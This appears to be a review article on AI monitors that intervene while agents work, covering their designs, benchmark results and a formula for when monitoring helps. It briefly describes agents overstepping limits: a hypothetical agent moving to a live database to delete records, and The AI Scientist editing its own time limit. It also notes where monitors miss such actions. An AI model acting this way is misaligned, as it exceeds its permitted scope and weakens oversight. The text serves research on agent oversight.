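# AI monitors that intervene while an agent works: how they are built, how they are tested, and when they help

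## What an intervening monitor is and what it is for

An intervening monitor is an AI model that reads another AI system's work while it is under way and can change what happens next. The system it watches is usually an agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps, mostly by calling tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a database. Developers use monitors to help agents finish their tasks or to stop them from doing harm. Most of the research on such monitors dates from 2025 and 2026.

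In a hypothetical example, a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from the test copy of its database and report how many it removed.

1. The agent lists the databases it can reach and finds two, the test copy and the live one.
2. It searches the test copy for duplicates, and the search times out.
3. It runs the same search again, with the same result.
4. It concludes that the test copy is broken and connects to the live database, where the search turns up 412 duplicates.
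5. It writes a command that would delete those 412 records from the live database.

Before the command runs, a monitor that has followed the agent's steps can forward it unchanged. It can add a hint, for instance that the task concerns the test copy and that a search over fewer records might finish in time. It can undo step 4, closing the connection and returning the agent to the point where the search had just failed. It can also block the command and tell the agent why, or pause the run until a person has reviewed it.

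The transcript (some papers say "trajectory") is the running record of the agent's messages, actions and tool results. When the monitor has to decide, it has only a prefix, the part of the transcript that exists so far. In this example, the prefix is fairly strong evidence of a problem by step 5. At step 3 it was not, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be stuck or may be about to try a smaller search, and the prefix looks the same in both cases.

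An intervention is anything the monitor does that alters the run. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), the monitor can only stop a run before the next call to the model, so an alarm after the last call changes nothing and the paper does not count it as an intervention. Papers also call the monitor a critic, supervisor, advisor, teacher or guard.

### The loop

Intervening monitors vary a lot in design, but they share a four-step loop. The monitor reads the transcript so far, decides whether to intervene, and acts; the agent then continues from the changed transcript. If the monitor does nothing, the agent continues as it would have without it.

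In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), a monitor checks a coding agent after it has reasoned about its next action and before that action runs. If the monitor finds no drift in the agent's behaviour, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a separate component, the advisor, supplies corrective advice. The two are separate because a single model that both judges and advises will base its advice on its own biased judgement.

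The deciding step can be much cruder. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a defence in which a small model scores every message and tool call from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness, and the system blocks anything that scores 0.5 or above. When it blocks a tool call, it tells the agent. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use simple rules, with no language model, to trigger a supervisor. The supervisor can then approve what the agent is doing, append a hint, replace a tool's output with a corrected version, or send another agent to verify a fact.

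A hint or a block notice stays in the transcript, and the agent reads it again before later steps, so an intervention can affect far more than the action that triggered it. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that limits what it adds. Its warnings name the constraint that the agent is about to violate without revealing the exact values the system expects, and once the agent has made the expected corrections, the system intervenes only to break repeated calls. Timing also matters, because some monitors check in the background while the agent keeps working, and *Cadence* (2026) points out that a serious mistake may then become irreparable before the check finishes.

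### What does not count as intervening

A log records a run but does not change it. Review after the run can find a great deal, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting records or moving money. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how people supervise agents in a computational biology laboratory, describes an error that only later review caught. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, and its figures fell within the accepted range. When the researchers went back through its steps, they saw that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

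Feedback in training differs from intervention because it changes how a model will behave in future runs, but not the run being judged. The same kind of model can give this feedback and monitor agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes an AI judge that serves as a reward model in training and as a monitor in deployment. The term "steering" also has different meanings in the literature. Passi and Singh use it for setting an agent's limits and instructions before the run starts, while in the work on coding agents above it means giving advice during the run.

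### Why a model does the supervising

Monitors are part of what researchers call scalable oversight, the effort to supervise more AI work, or harder work, than people can check unaided. The emphasis has changed over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to 2016, when it meant making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasized difficulty, writing of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses the term to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to deployment instead of training and proposes a protocol for deployed agents.

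The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives two reasons why people cannot oversee AI systems alone: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate. Agents make both problems worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they may act faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. That is too much to read to check one quiz answer, and a person who wanted to intervene would have had to read it while the agents were working.

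*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early experiment that measured how much human labour intervention requires. A person watched every frame while a program learned to play Atari video games, and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic, such as the paddle in Pong coming too close to the bottom of the screen. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it permanently replaced the person. In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophe occurred. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001, and the game-playing program found situations that the Blocker misjudged. The researchers estimated that the human phase would have taken years for some other Atari games.

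Google DeepMind argues for delegating oversight to AI because a limited amount of careful human checking may keep a system's average behaviour acceptable yet miss the one context in a thousand where it does something terrible. An AI judge can check far more actions, but it will be less precise than careful human oversight and typically weaker than the system it watches. It should therefore detect when it is uncertain and ask for help, and pausing the agent allows time for this. It is unclear how much a weaker supervisor can catch, and early estimates are not comforting. Engels modelled oversight as a contest between players with chess-style ratings, in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. At a gap of 400 points in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10.0% of the time when the task was to catch a hidden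 flaw in code.

### Two purposes

In the database case, one good hint might both prevent harm and help the agent finish the task. If the agent goes back to the test copy and narrows its search, the company gets its duplicates removed and keeps its live records. If the monitor instead blocks the deletion and the agent gives up, the monitor has prevented harm but the task has still failed. If the agent ignores the hint, the monitor has failed at both, though a block would have saved the records.

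How a monitor should be measured depends on its purpose. A monitor meant to help should be judged by its average effect over many tasks, and it may be useful without raising the success rate. Lin and colleagues tested their supervisor on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing and other tools. The agents solved 50.91% of the questions both with and without the supervisor, but used 29.68% fewer tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) with it. An average is a poor measure of a monitor that guards against harm, because a single missed harmful action may outweigh a thousand good ones.

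That difference changes where to set the alarm threshold. Saunders and colleagues distinguished sub-optimal actions, such as a car driving slowly while it learns, from actions an overseer would never accept, such as hitting a pedestrian. They therefore set the Blocker to stop every catastrophe, accepting false alarms, and saw no sign that blocking slowed learning. False alarms may do more harm with language-model agents. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that interruptions can make runs fail that would have succeeded, so a false alarm can itself prevent an agent from finishing its task.

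What a monitor can see also limits what it can do. The judge in *ORBIT* sees only the current action, not the history. That can be enough to refuse a deletion, but the judge cannot suggest a narrower deletion without having seen the failed searches. In the system of Lin and colleagues, rules trigger the supervisor when they detect explicit errors, wasteful repetition or overlong tool output. These rules miss an agent that deletes the wrong records in one clean command.

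The two aims sometimes conflict directly. Passi and Singh recall tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. If a monitor's only aim is to get experiments finished, there is no reason for it to flag that edit.

How early the monitor must understand the situation also depends on the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. In the Atari experiments, a player could avoid the catastrophes at the last moment, and the overseer needed no skill at the game. When a player loses a point in Pong, however, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Many of the errors that make an agent fail at its task presumably also come well before the failure, and a monitor has to recognise them while there is still time to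 intervene.

### Where the idea came from

The Blocker already monitored an agent and intervened while it played video games. Work on language models reached this point more gradually, starting with feedback on individual steps of reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels marking steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems as right, wrong or unclear. They used these labels to train a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's work. When used to choose among many finished solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than a reward model trained only on final answers. Because the two had been trained on different sets of solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison at a smaller scale on identical data, and step-by-step feedback again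 gave better results. Labeling each step shows where the first mistake is. But this reward model only ranked finished solutions, so the solver got no feedback from it while working.

Critic models describe in words what is wrong with a piece of work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts that by 2022 researchers had fine-tuned a language model on human-written critiques, and that its comments helped both people and other models find problems in summaries. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained critics to find bugs in code, and people who used them caught more bugs than people who worked alone. In both cases the critic advised whoever was judging the work.

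Several groups reported gains from self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced those gains to problems with the comparisons. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems without outside help, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which protected every answer that was already right. Another method had several copies of a model debate each other, but it scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a plain majority vote using the same number of responses, nine. In a further case, the original prompt had been poor. With a better prompt, the model scored 81.8% on a constrained writing task at the first attempt and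 75.1% after self-correction.

Challenging a model's answer can make it less accurate, even when the challenge contains no information. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions, then questioned each answer in one of five wordings. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. GPT-4 held up better than most, changing 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because it had far more right answers than wrong ones. The study tested 2023 models on single questions, and later agents may be less easily swayed. The result still matters for monitors because every hint they give also interrupts the agent.

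By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using critics during an agent's run, and the results were again disappointing, though in a new way. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic that distinguished failing runs from successful ones well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when they let it intervene in a question-answering test, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38%.

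They could see the fall because they had also run the same agent on the same tasks without the critic. Bowman and colleagues had made similar comparisons in their work on scalable oversight. People answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant, and the researchers compared their scores with those of the assistant alone and of the same people unaided. The assisted people beat the assistant by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Each of the two tasks had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did so well unaided (84% against 57% for the others on one task) that the premise of the experiment no longer held. With so few participants, the choice of whom to include can affect the result.

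Comparing an agent's results with and without a monitor is the obvious test, but it does not fully explain a gain. The monitored agent also gets extra computation, text and chances to reconsider, and some runs will turn out differently by luck. Interpreting a reported gain therefore requires knowing whether the monitored agent was compared with the same agent left alone, the same agent given unlimited computation to reconsider its own work, or the same agent interrupted at random by an empty message.

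## What the monitor reads, when it runs and what it can do

Anyone who builds a monitor to help an agent finish its task must choose how much of the transcript the monitor reads, when it runs, and what it may change. Six systems from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in these respects. Lin and colleagues tested SupervisorAgent on GAIA, where it saved tokens without raising the success rate. LivePlan, from *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, and Cadence, from the paper of the same name, both watch agents that fix bugs. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Meta runs beside its engineers' coding assistants. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) describes a coach attached to an agent that explores unfamiliar code. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of eight agents that tries to improve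 on published AI methods. One of them, AgentMonitor, checks for stalled experiments.

| System | What it reads | When it runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupervisorAgent | The task, one agent's recent steps and a summary of the latest one; sometimes the records of all agents | When a rule fires, and every few steps | Approve, add guidance, replace a tool's output, call a verifier |
| LivePlan | Rules read every step; an advisor model reads the steps since the last advice | Before every action; the advisor only when a rule fires | Add advice, or refuse the action and add advice |
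| Wink | The whole transcript so far | In the background, at fixed intervals | Add guidance |
| Cadence | The steps since the last check, earlier guidance and the proposed next step | Every 5 to 20 steps, depending on earlier verdicts | Add guidance, or discard the proposed step |
| Zhuo and Liu's coach | The current action and a report from judges who read the transcript so far | Every turn | Pass, hint, or refuse to let the agent finish |
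| AgentMonitor | The record of a long experiment | While the experiment runs | Break a deadlock |

### Inputs

A monitor that reads only the latest step, like the judge in *ORBIT*, uses little compute but cannot spot a loop, because a search the agent has already tried four times looks like a first attempt when seen on its own. Wink reads everything up to the moment of the check, so it can find loops, but each check takes more compute as the run grows. LivePlan and Cadence limit the compute by giving their models the task description, recent guidance and only the latest stretch of the transcript. Including the guidance makes sense because a monitor that cannot see its earlier advice may repeat it after the agent has tried it and failed.

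SupervisorAgent works largely from summaries. When it suspects wasted effort, it also reads the records of the other agents in the team, which can help it spot repeated attempts. In one test case, an unsupervised team looking for a particular blog post sent out three search agents in turn, and all three failed. A monitor reading only the third agent's record would not have seen that two others had already tried.

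What a monitor can do also depends on whether it reads an action before or after the action runs. LivePlan and Cadence read a proposed action before it runs, so they can stop it. SupervisorAgent and Wink read an action together with its result, so they can only influence what the agent does next.

### SupervisorAgent, step by step

Lin and colleagues attached SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, a software library that lets one agent hand parts of a task to others. After every step, SupervisorAgent applies four rule-based checks in order. The settings below are for GAIA.

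1. If a sub-agent has just delivered its final report, the supervisor condenses the report for the agent in charge.
2. If the step produced an error, the supervisor diagnoses it, except for a few known tool failures that the agent can handle alone.
3. If the agent has made the same tool call five times in a row, or has reached a multiple of eight steps, the supervisor looks for wasted effort.
4. If the tool's output is longer than 3,000 characters, the supervisor condenses it.

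The supervisor reviews only steps that match at least one of these conditions. The check at every eighth step runs whether or not anything looks wrong, so the design combines rules with a fixed interval.

Once a rule fires, the supervising model receives a context window containing the agent's name, the overall task, the agent's part of that task, its recent actions with summaries of their results, and a summary of the latest step. When it suspects wasted effort, the system also includes the record of all agents.

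The rule that triggered the supervisor also limits what it can do. After an error, the supervisor must intervene. It can add guidance without changing the tool's output, replace the output with a corrected version, or send a question to a verifier, a separate agent with its own tools, and add the findings to the output. When the concern is wasted effort, it can add guidance or approve, because repetitive work is sometimes the best way forward. When the output is too long, the supervisor can only replace it. Whenever it replaces an output, it tells the agent. It can give guidance at most twice on any part of a task, so that it doesn't keep repeating itself to an agent that does not respond.

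In the blog-post case, the question was which meat a dog-harness maker had mentioned in a story dated 8 December 2022. The supervised agent was paging through an 82-page blog when the supervisor told it to search by date. At a later check, the supervisor approved the agent's work. It then cut the search agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, and the report contained the answer, bacon. The hint was sensible, but it was not the only difference between the two runs, because the unsupervised team had been searching another brand's website.

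With supervision, the success rate on GAIA rose from 19.23% to 26.92% at the hardest level and fell from 53.49% to 51.16% at the middle level, a change of about two questions in each case. The supervised system used about 371,000 tokens per task, including roughly 15% for the supervisor itself, compared with about 528,000 for the unsupervised system. Tasks took longer with supervision, averaging 321 seconds instead of 234.

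Lin and colleagues then removed the supervisor's abilities one at a time. Removing its ability to condense long outputs cut the token saving from 29.68% to 15.96% and eliminated nearly all of the delay. Removing error correction lowered the success rate to 47.88%, and removing guidance lowered it to 48.48%. They conclude that both abilities are necessary, but the drops amount to four or five questions out of about 160, and ordinary variation between runs could produce them. Condensing can also hurt performance. Some of what looks like clutter, such as the structure of a web page, helped agents navigate, and scores fell by a little over one point on a reading test and on a set of simple programming problems.

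The benefits looked larger on the 30 GAIA tasks that used the most tokens, where supervision halved token use and raised the success rate from 40.00% to 46.67%, a gain of two tasks. If the researchers chose those tasks by their token use in the unsupervised runs, the halving overstates the supervisor's effect, because a task that used unusually many tokens in one run will tend to use fewer in the next, even without supervision.

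All these results compare the supervised system with the same system unsupervised, or with a supervisor that can do less. It would also be useful to compare it with a plain summariser applied to every long tool output, because condensing accounts for nearly half of the token saving and may not need a supervisor. None of the comparisons triggered the supervisor at random moments, which would show whether the moments set by its rules are better than random ones.

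### Rules and fixed intervals

LivePlan evaluates the agent by applying rules to two records. One is a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions, in which a loop appears as a path back to an earlier point. The other is the sequence of phases the agent has gone through: finding the bug, reproducing it, patching the code and validating the patch.

The rules look for ten patterns. LivePlan blocks the proposed action for five of them: patching before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting an unvalidated patch, looping in reasoning, and looping in actions. For the other five, which include staying too long in one phase, it only gives advice after the action has run. The limit of seven steps per phase is based on unmonitored runs, where the longest stretch averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it failed. Because these averages are so close, the rule will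 often flag work that is going well, which is a good reason to advise rather than block. LivePlan also stops blocking after five refusals in a row so that the agent cannot stall indefinitely.

The advice is either a stock message or a stronger model's recommendation for the next step. LivePlan calls that model only if at least five steps have passed since its last advice.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software issues. With LivePlan, the success rate rose from 21.76% to 34.09% for an agent running on DeepSeek-V3, from 13.17% to 28.41% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to 57.95% on the stronger MiniMax-M2.5. With stock messages alone, the rates were 25.00%, 18.94% and 54.17%, in the same order. Removing the rules and calling the advisor every five steps gave 28.79%, 26.14% and 54.54%.

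LivePlan outperformed the periodic advisor mostly because it caused fewer failures. Across the three agents, the periodic advisor led to solutions for 99 tasks that the agents had failed without a monitor, and LivePlan did so for 92. But agents with the periodic advisor failed 44 tasks that they had solved without a monitor, compared with 11 for LivePlan. The rules were not very selective about which runs to interrupt, since they called the advisor in 83% to 94% of them. But they interrupted less often, averaging 1.5 to 3 times per run, compared with 3.3 to 7.4 for the periodic advisor.

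One failed run shows how periodic checks can be both wrong and late. At step 10, the agent opened the exact place where the bug was. The advisor checked at that step, wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the bug, and told it to explore further. The advisor suggested a patch at step 15, but by then the agent had decided to stop.

LivePlan and the periodic version used the same advisor, so a stronger advisor cannot explain LivePlan's lead. The lead could come from when LivePlan intervenes, from the rule's diagnosis, which it passes to the advisor as a hint, or from both. Testing a version that gives the same kind of hint equally often, but at random moments, would separate the two effects. LivePlan's lead over the unmonitored agent is even harder to interpret, because the advisor was a more capable model than the agent.

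Wink runs in the background so that engineers do not have to wait. It looks for departures from instructions, loops and repeated tool failures, and adds guidance to the conversation as soon as the guidance is ready. Nanda and colleagues found that some of this guidance arrived after the agent had already recovered on its own.

Agents recovered in 90.93% of the runs with a single intervention, according to a judge model that checked whether the same trouble returned. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes agents that would have recovered anyway. In a separate, more informative experiment, Wink only detected trouble on some live traffic and also sent guidance on the rest. It flagged trouble in 18.61% of checks without guidance and 15.14% with it, a reduction of about a fifth. The detection-only group is a pass-through control, in which the monitor runs but changes nothing. Such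 controls are rare in this literature.

Meta also split its live traffic in half for 15 days and switched Wink on for one half. With Wink on, the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, token use per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Wink was tested with better controls than LivePlan, but neither Wink experiment measured the most important outcome, how often the agents' code was correct.

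### Cadence

*Cadence* first tests the weaknesses of existing monitors on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing and feature-writing tasks. An agent working alone solved 145 of them and failed 155. It then repeated all the tasks with a monitor that gave guidance at fixed intervals. Of the tasks the agent had failed alone, 23.87% succeeded with checks every three steps and 14.19% with checks every 15 steps. Of the tasks it had solved alone, at least 88.28% succeeded again at every interval tested. *Cadence* concludes that runs that are going badly need frequent checks and runs that are going well do not. The experiment did not include a second run without the monitor, which would probably also have solved some tasks the first run failed and failed some it solved, so the difference between intervals is more reliable than the rates themselves.

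The other experiment was meant to find failures that rules miss. With LivePlan attached, an agent failed 152 of the 300 tasks, and no rule fired in 35 of those failed runs. In these 35, the agent changed the wrong code, wrote faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, but its sequence of actions looked normal.

Cadence uses a language model to judge the run, first at step 5 and then at intervals that depend on the verdict. If the run is on track or has only minor faults, the verdict is "advisory". Cadence then lets the proposed step go ahead, adds guidance, and lengthens the wait before the next check by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the verdict is "replacement". Cadence then discards the proposed step, shows the agent its guidance and asks for a new step, and resets the wait to five steps. Cadence must give guidance at every check,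 even when the run is on track.

The main test used two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, as the monitor. The agent mini-swe-agent writes free-form shell commands, while Moatless chooses from 11 named tools.

| Monitor | Tasks solved by mini-swe-agent | Tasks solved by Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.00% | 24.00% |
| Rules with stock messages | 24.00% | 25.67% |
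| LivePlan | 26.67% | 35.33% |
| Guidance every 3 steps | 33.33% | 33.00% |
| Guidance every 5 steps | 34.00% | 30.67% |
| Guidance every 7 steps | 26.33% | 31.00% |
| Cadence | 42.33% | 39.67% |

Cadence did best with both agents, and its leads are unlikely to be due to chance, except the one over LivePlan on Moatless. The table also shows a drawback of rules, which is that they can work better with one agent than with another. LivePlan beat every fixed interval on Moatless, where a tool's name shows what the agent is doing, but lost to intervals of three and five steps on mini-swe-agent, where the same command can serve many purposes. Its rules did not carry over from one agent to the other, so Cadence's developers had to write a new set for Moatless. Lin and colleagues also had to adapt SupervisorAgent. For OAgents, whose normal outputs are long, they raised the length limit from 3,000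 to 10,000 characters. For AWorld, they dropped the outside rules and instructed the agent to call the supervisor at set stages of its work.

The developers tested the two parts of Cadence separately on mini-swe-agent, and the adaptive schedule seemed to help less than the design suggests. When the monitor could still give both verdicts but checked every five steps, the agent solved 42.00% of the tasks, practically the same as with the full system. With a check every three steps, it solved 45.67%, but chance could explain the difference from full Cadence. The adaptive schedule did save tokens, using 1.03 million per task compared with about 1.2 million for either of those fixed intervals. Checking every seven steps used as few tokens as the adaptive schedule, but the agent solved only 33.33% of the tasks.

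Letting Cadence discard a step seems to have mattered more for the success rate. With a check every five steps, the success rate was 34.00% when Cadence could only advise and 42.00% when it could also replace steps. Under the adaptive schedule, success fell to 35.00% when it could only advise and to 38.00% when it could only replace. Two experts also identified 112 successful runs, across both agents, in which the monitor had corrected a mistake that would probably have made the run fail. Replacement was decisive in 88 of them. Discarding a step before it runs is also simpler than rollback, which has to undo a step that has already run.

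In one of these runs, the agent had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, deletes certain records. Django deletes these records with a fast method, but the agent had changed the standard one. Cadence stopped the agent from submitting its patch and told it to change the fast method instead. The stronger model, GPT-5.2, therefore supplied a large part of the solution. The published comparisons do not include GPT-5.2 solving the tasks alone, so they cannot show whether monitoring a weaker agent is better than replacing it. When the agent ran on GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.33% of the tasks unaided, Cadence raised the rate by only 4.67 points and increased token use by almost a third.

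Extra computation cannot explain the gain on mini-swe-agent, because the monitored runs used fewer tokens in total than the unmonitored ones (1.03 million per task against 1.42 million). It could explain the gain on Moatless, where the monitored runs used 50% more tokens. The gain also depends on the settings. Four other combinations of starting interval and growth gave between 34.00% and 41.00% on the same 300 tasks, so the headline figure comes from the best of five combinations.

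Many runs failed even though the monitor gave good advice. The developers examined 284 failed runs and blamed the monitor for 57.7% of them, mostly because it had misdiagnosed the problem or given poor guidance. In another 39.4%, the guidance was correct and the agent accepted it but carried out only part of it. The agent ignored the guidance entirely in the other 2.8%. In one case, an agent on LivePlan similarly followed only some of the five correct instructions it received, reversed one of its own correct edits and submitted an incomplete patch.

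### The coach and the limits of feedback

Zhuo and Liu studied how far outside feedback can steer an agent while it explores code. Their agent, Ada, reads a software project without changing it and stops when it judges that it has understood enough. In the coached runs, a panel of judges reads the transcript at every turn and writes a diagnosis. The coach receives the diagnosis together with Ada's current action and chooses one of three responses:

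- PASS returns the tool's result unchanged.
- HINT returns the result with strategic guidance added.
- REJECT turns down Ada's attempt to conclude, explains why, and makes the run continue.

REJECT targets a decision that rules can check only crudely. LivePlan can detect that an agent has not validated its patch, but counting steps or phases doesn't show whether an agent has understood a project.

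The study covers 408 runs on six software projects, with several models and starting conditions, and compares coached runs with uncoached ones. Zhuo and Liu asked whether coaching would improve Ada's answers or reveal a limit on what outside feedback can change, and they report finding such a limit. This fits the incomplete follow-through in the Cadence runs. The study provides weaker evidence about success rates, because exploring code has no pass-or-fail result and the researchers designed their set-up to observe behaviour, not to rank performance. To rule out the effect of interruption alone, they would also need runs in which the coach sent empty messages.

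When agents follow advice imperfectly, giving them more detailed instructions can make matters worse. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* also tested SAGE, which reviews a finished run, writes a new plan and starts the agent again, rather than intervening during the run. SAGE lowered the success rate of two of the three agents. In one case, its plan included work in a file that did not exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it. LivePlan's advisor recommends only the next step, partly to avoid tying the agent to a bad plan.

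AgentMonitor, the monitor in AutoSOTA, tracks the state of a whole experiment and intervenes when it reaches a deadlock. Agents that set up other people's research code often get stuck trying to fix bugs they have imagined. A second agent repairs errors, and a third guards against improvements that come from breaking the evaluation's rules. The full team of eight agents produced better-performing versions of the methods in 105 papers, taking about five hours for each. Li and colleagues measured those gains against the original methods, so they are evidence for the team as a whole. Measuring AgentMonitor's contribution would require running the same team without it.

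## Rescued tasks and spoiled tasks

A monitor can change the outcome of many tasks and still barely move the success rate, because the tasks it rescues and the tasks it spoils cancel out. In the LivePlan tests, spoiled tasks offset almost half of the periodic advisor's rescues. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula for deciding when to leave a monitor off.

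### Four possible outcomes

If an agent attempts the same tasks twice, once without the monitor and once with it, each task falls into one of four groups. In one round of tests, Vasudev and colleagues gave 100 questions to an agent running on the model Qwen-3-8B, with these results:

| | Solved with the monitor | Failed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without it | 47 | 11 (spoiled) |
| Failed without it | 7 (rescued) | 35 |

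The agent solved 58 questions alone and 54 with the monitor. Three rates describe what happened:

- The failure rate without the monitor, p, is 42 out of 100, or 0.42.
- The recovery rate, r, is the share of those 42 failures that became successes: 7 out of 42, or 0.17.
- The disruption rate, d, is the share of the 58 successes that became failures: 11 out of 58, or 0.19.

Rescued tasks make up p·r of all tasks, and spoiled tasks make up (1 − p)·d. The monitor therefore changes the success rate by

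p·r − (1 − p)·d

which here is 0.07 − 0.11, a loss of four points. The monitor breaks even when p·r equals (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p·(r + d) = d, so the break-even failure rate is d/(r + d). If the agent fails more often than that without the monitor, the monitor raises the success rate, and if it fails less often, the monitor lowers it. In this example the break-even rate is 53%, well above the agent's 42%.

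The paper applies the formula to a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent does by typing commands in a simulated home. Without the monitor, the agent failed 89% of the tasks. With r at 0.12 and d at 0.56, the break-even failure rate is about 82%, and the formula predicts that the monitor raises the success rate by about 4.5 points. The monitor spoiled more than half of the tasks that the agent could solve alone, but there were so few of these that it rescued more tasks than it spoiled. If the agent failed only 40% of the tasks and r and d stayed the same, the monitor would lower the success rate by about 29 points.

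Comparing r with d is not enough to tell whether interventions help, because the two rates are shares of different groups and their effect depends on how large each group is. In the pilot, d was more than four times r, yet the formula predicts a gain. The paper sometimes compares only the two rates, for instance when it claims that repeated interventions compound the harm if d is larger than r and compound the benefit if r is larger.

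### The experiment

Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict whether a run would fail. It was less than a tenth the size of the smallest agent it monitored. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways, neither of which told the agent what was wrong. Rollback undid the agent's step and let the agent try again. A warning added to the transcript said that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and asked the agent to reconsider.

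The critic's accuracy, 0.94, is an AUROC, which means the critic gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run 94% of the time.

Vasudev and colleagues tested each intervention with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated scores, rescaled to better match the predicted probabilities to how often runs fail. The agents ran on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several sources, 30 tasks from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld, each three times.

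| Agent and benchmark | No monitor | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, GAIA | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| GLM-4.7, GAIA | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
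| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | – | – |

The interventions clearly harmed MiniMax-M2.1. Rollback lowered its performance by 26 points on HotPotQA and, with calibrated scores, by 30 points on GAIA. In most cases, the warnings lowered it slightly more. Many of these runs ended without an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of such runs rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because one intervention led to another until the agent ran out of steps.

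The other results are less certain. The researchers estimate that the GAIA test could reliably detect only changes of 12 points or more because it had just 30 tasks. The other two agents' losses on that test were all smaller. Those losses still fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that monitors hurt agents that mostly succeed, because Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks without a monitor and did worse with every version of it.

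The paper claims one clear gain, of 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with uncalibrated warnings. This is less than the four points that the test could reliably detect, and it is the best result among at least four versions. The paper reports a 1.4% probability of such a gain arising by chance. If that figure is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, the paper's method of correcting for multiple tests would raise it to at least 5.6%. The researchers call the gain directional evidence, not a precise estimate.

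In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family, completed 81% of 75 ALFWorld tasks unaided. Both the model and the set-up differed, so it is hard to know which mattered more. But a developer whose agent completes 6% of such tasks has far more to gain from improving the agent than from adding a monitor that raises the rate by three percentage points.

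### Why accurate predictions did not help

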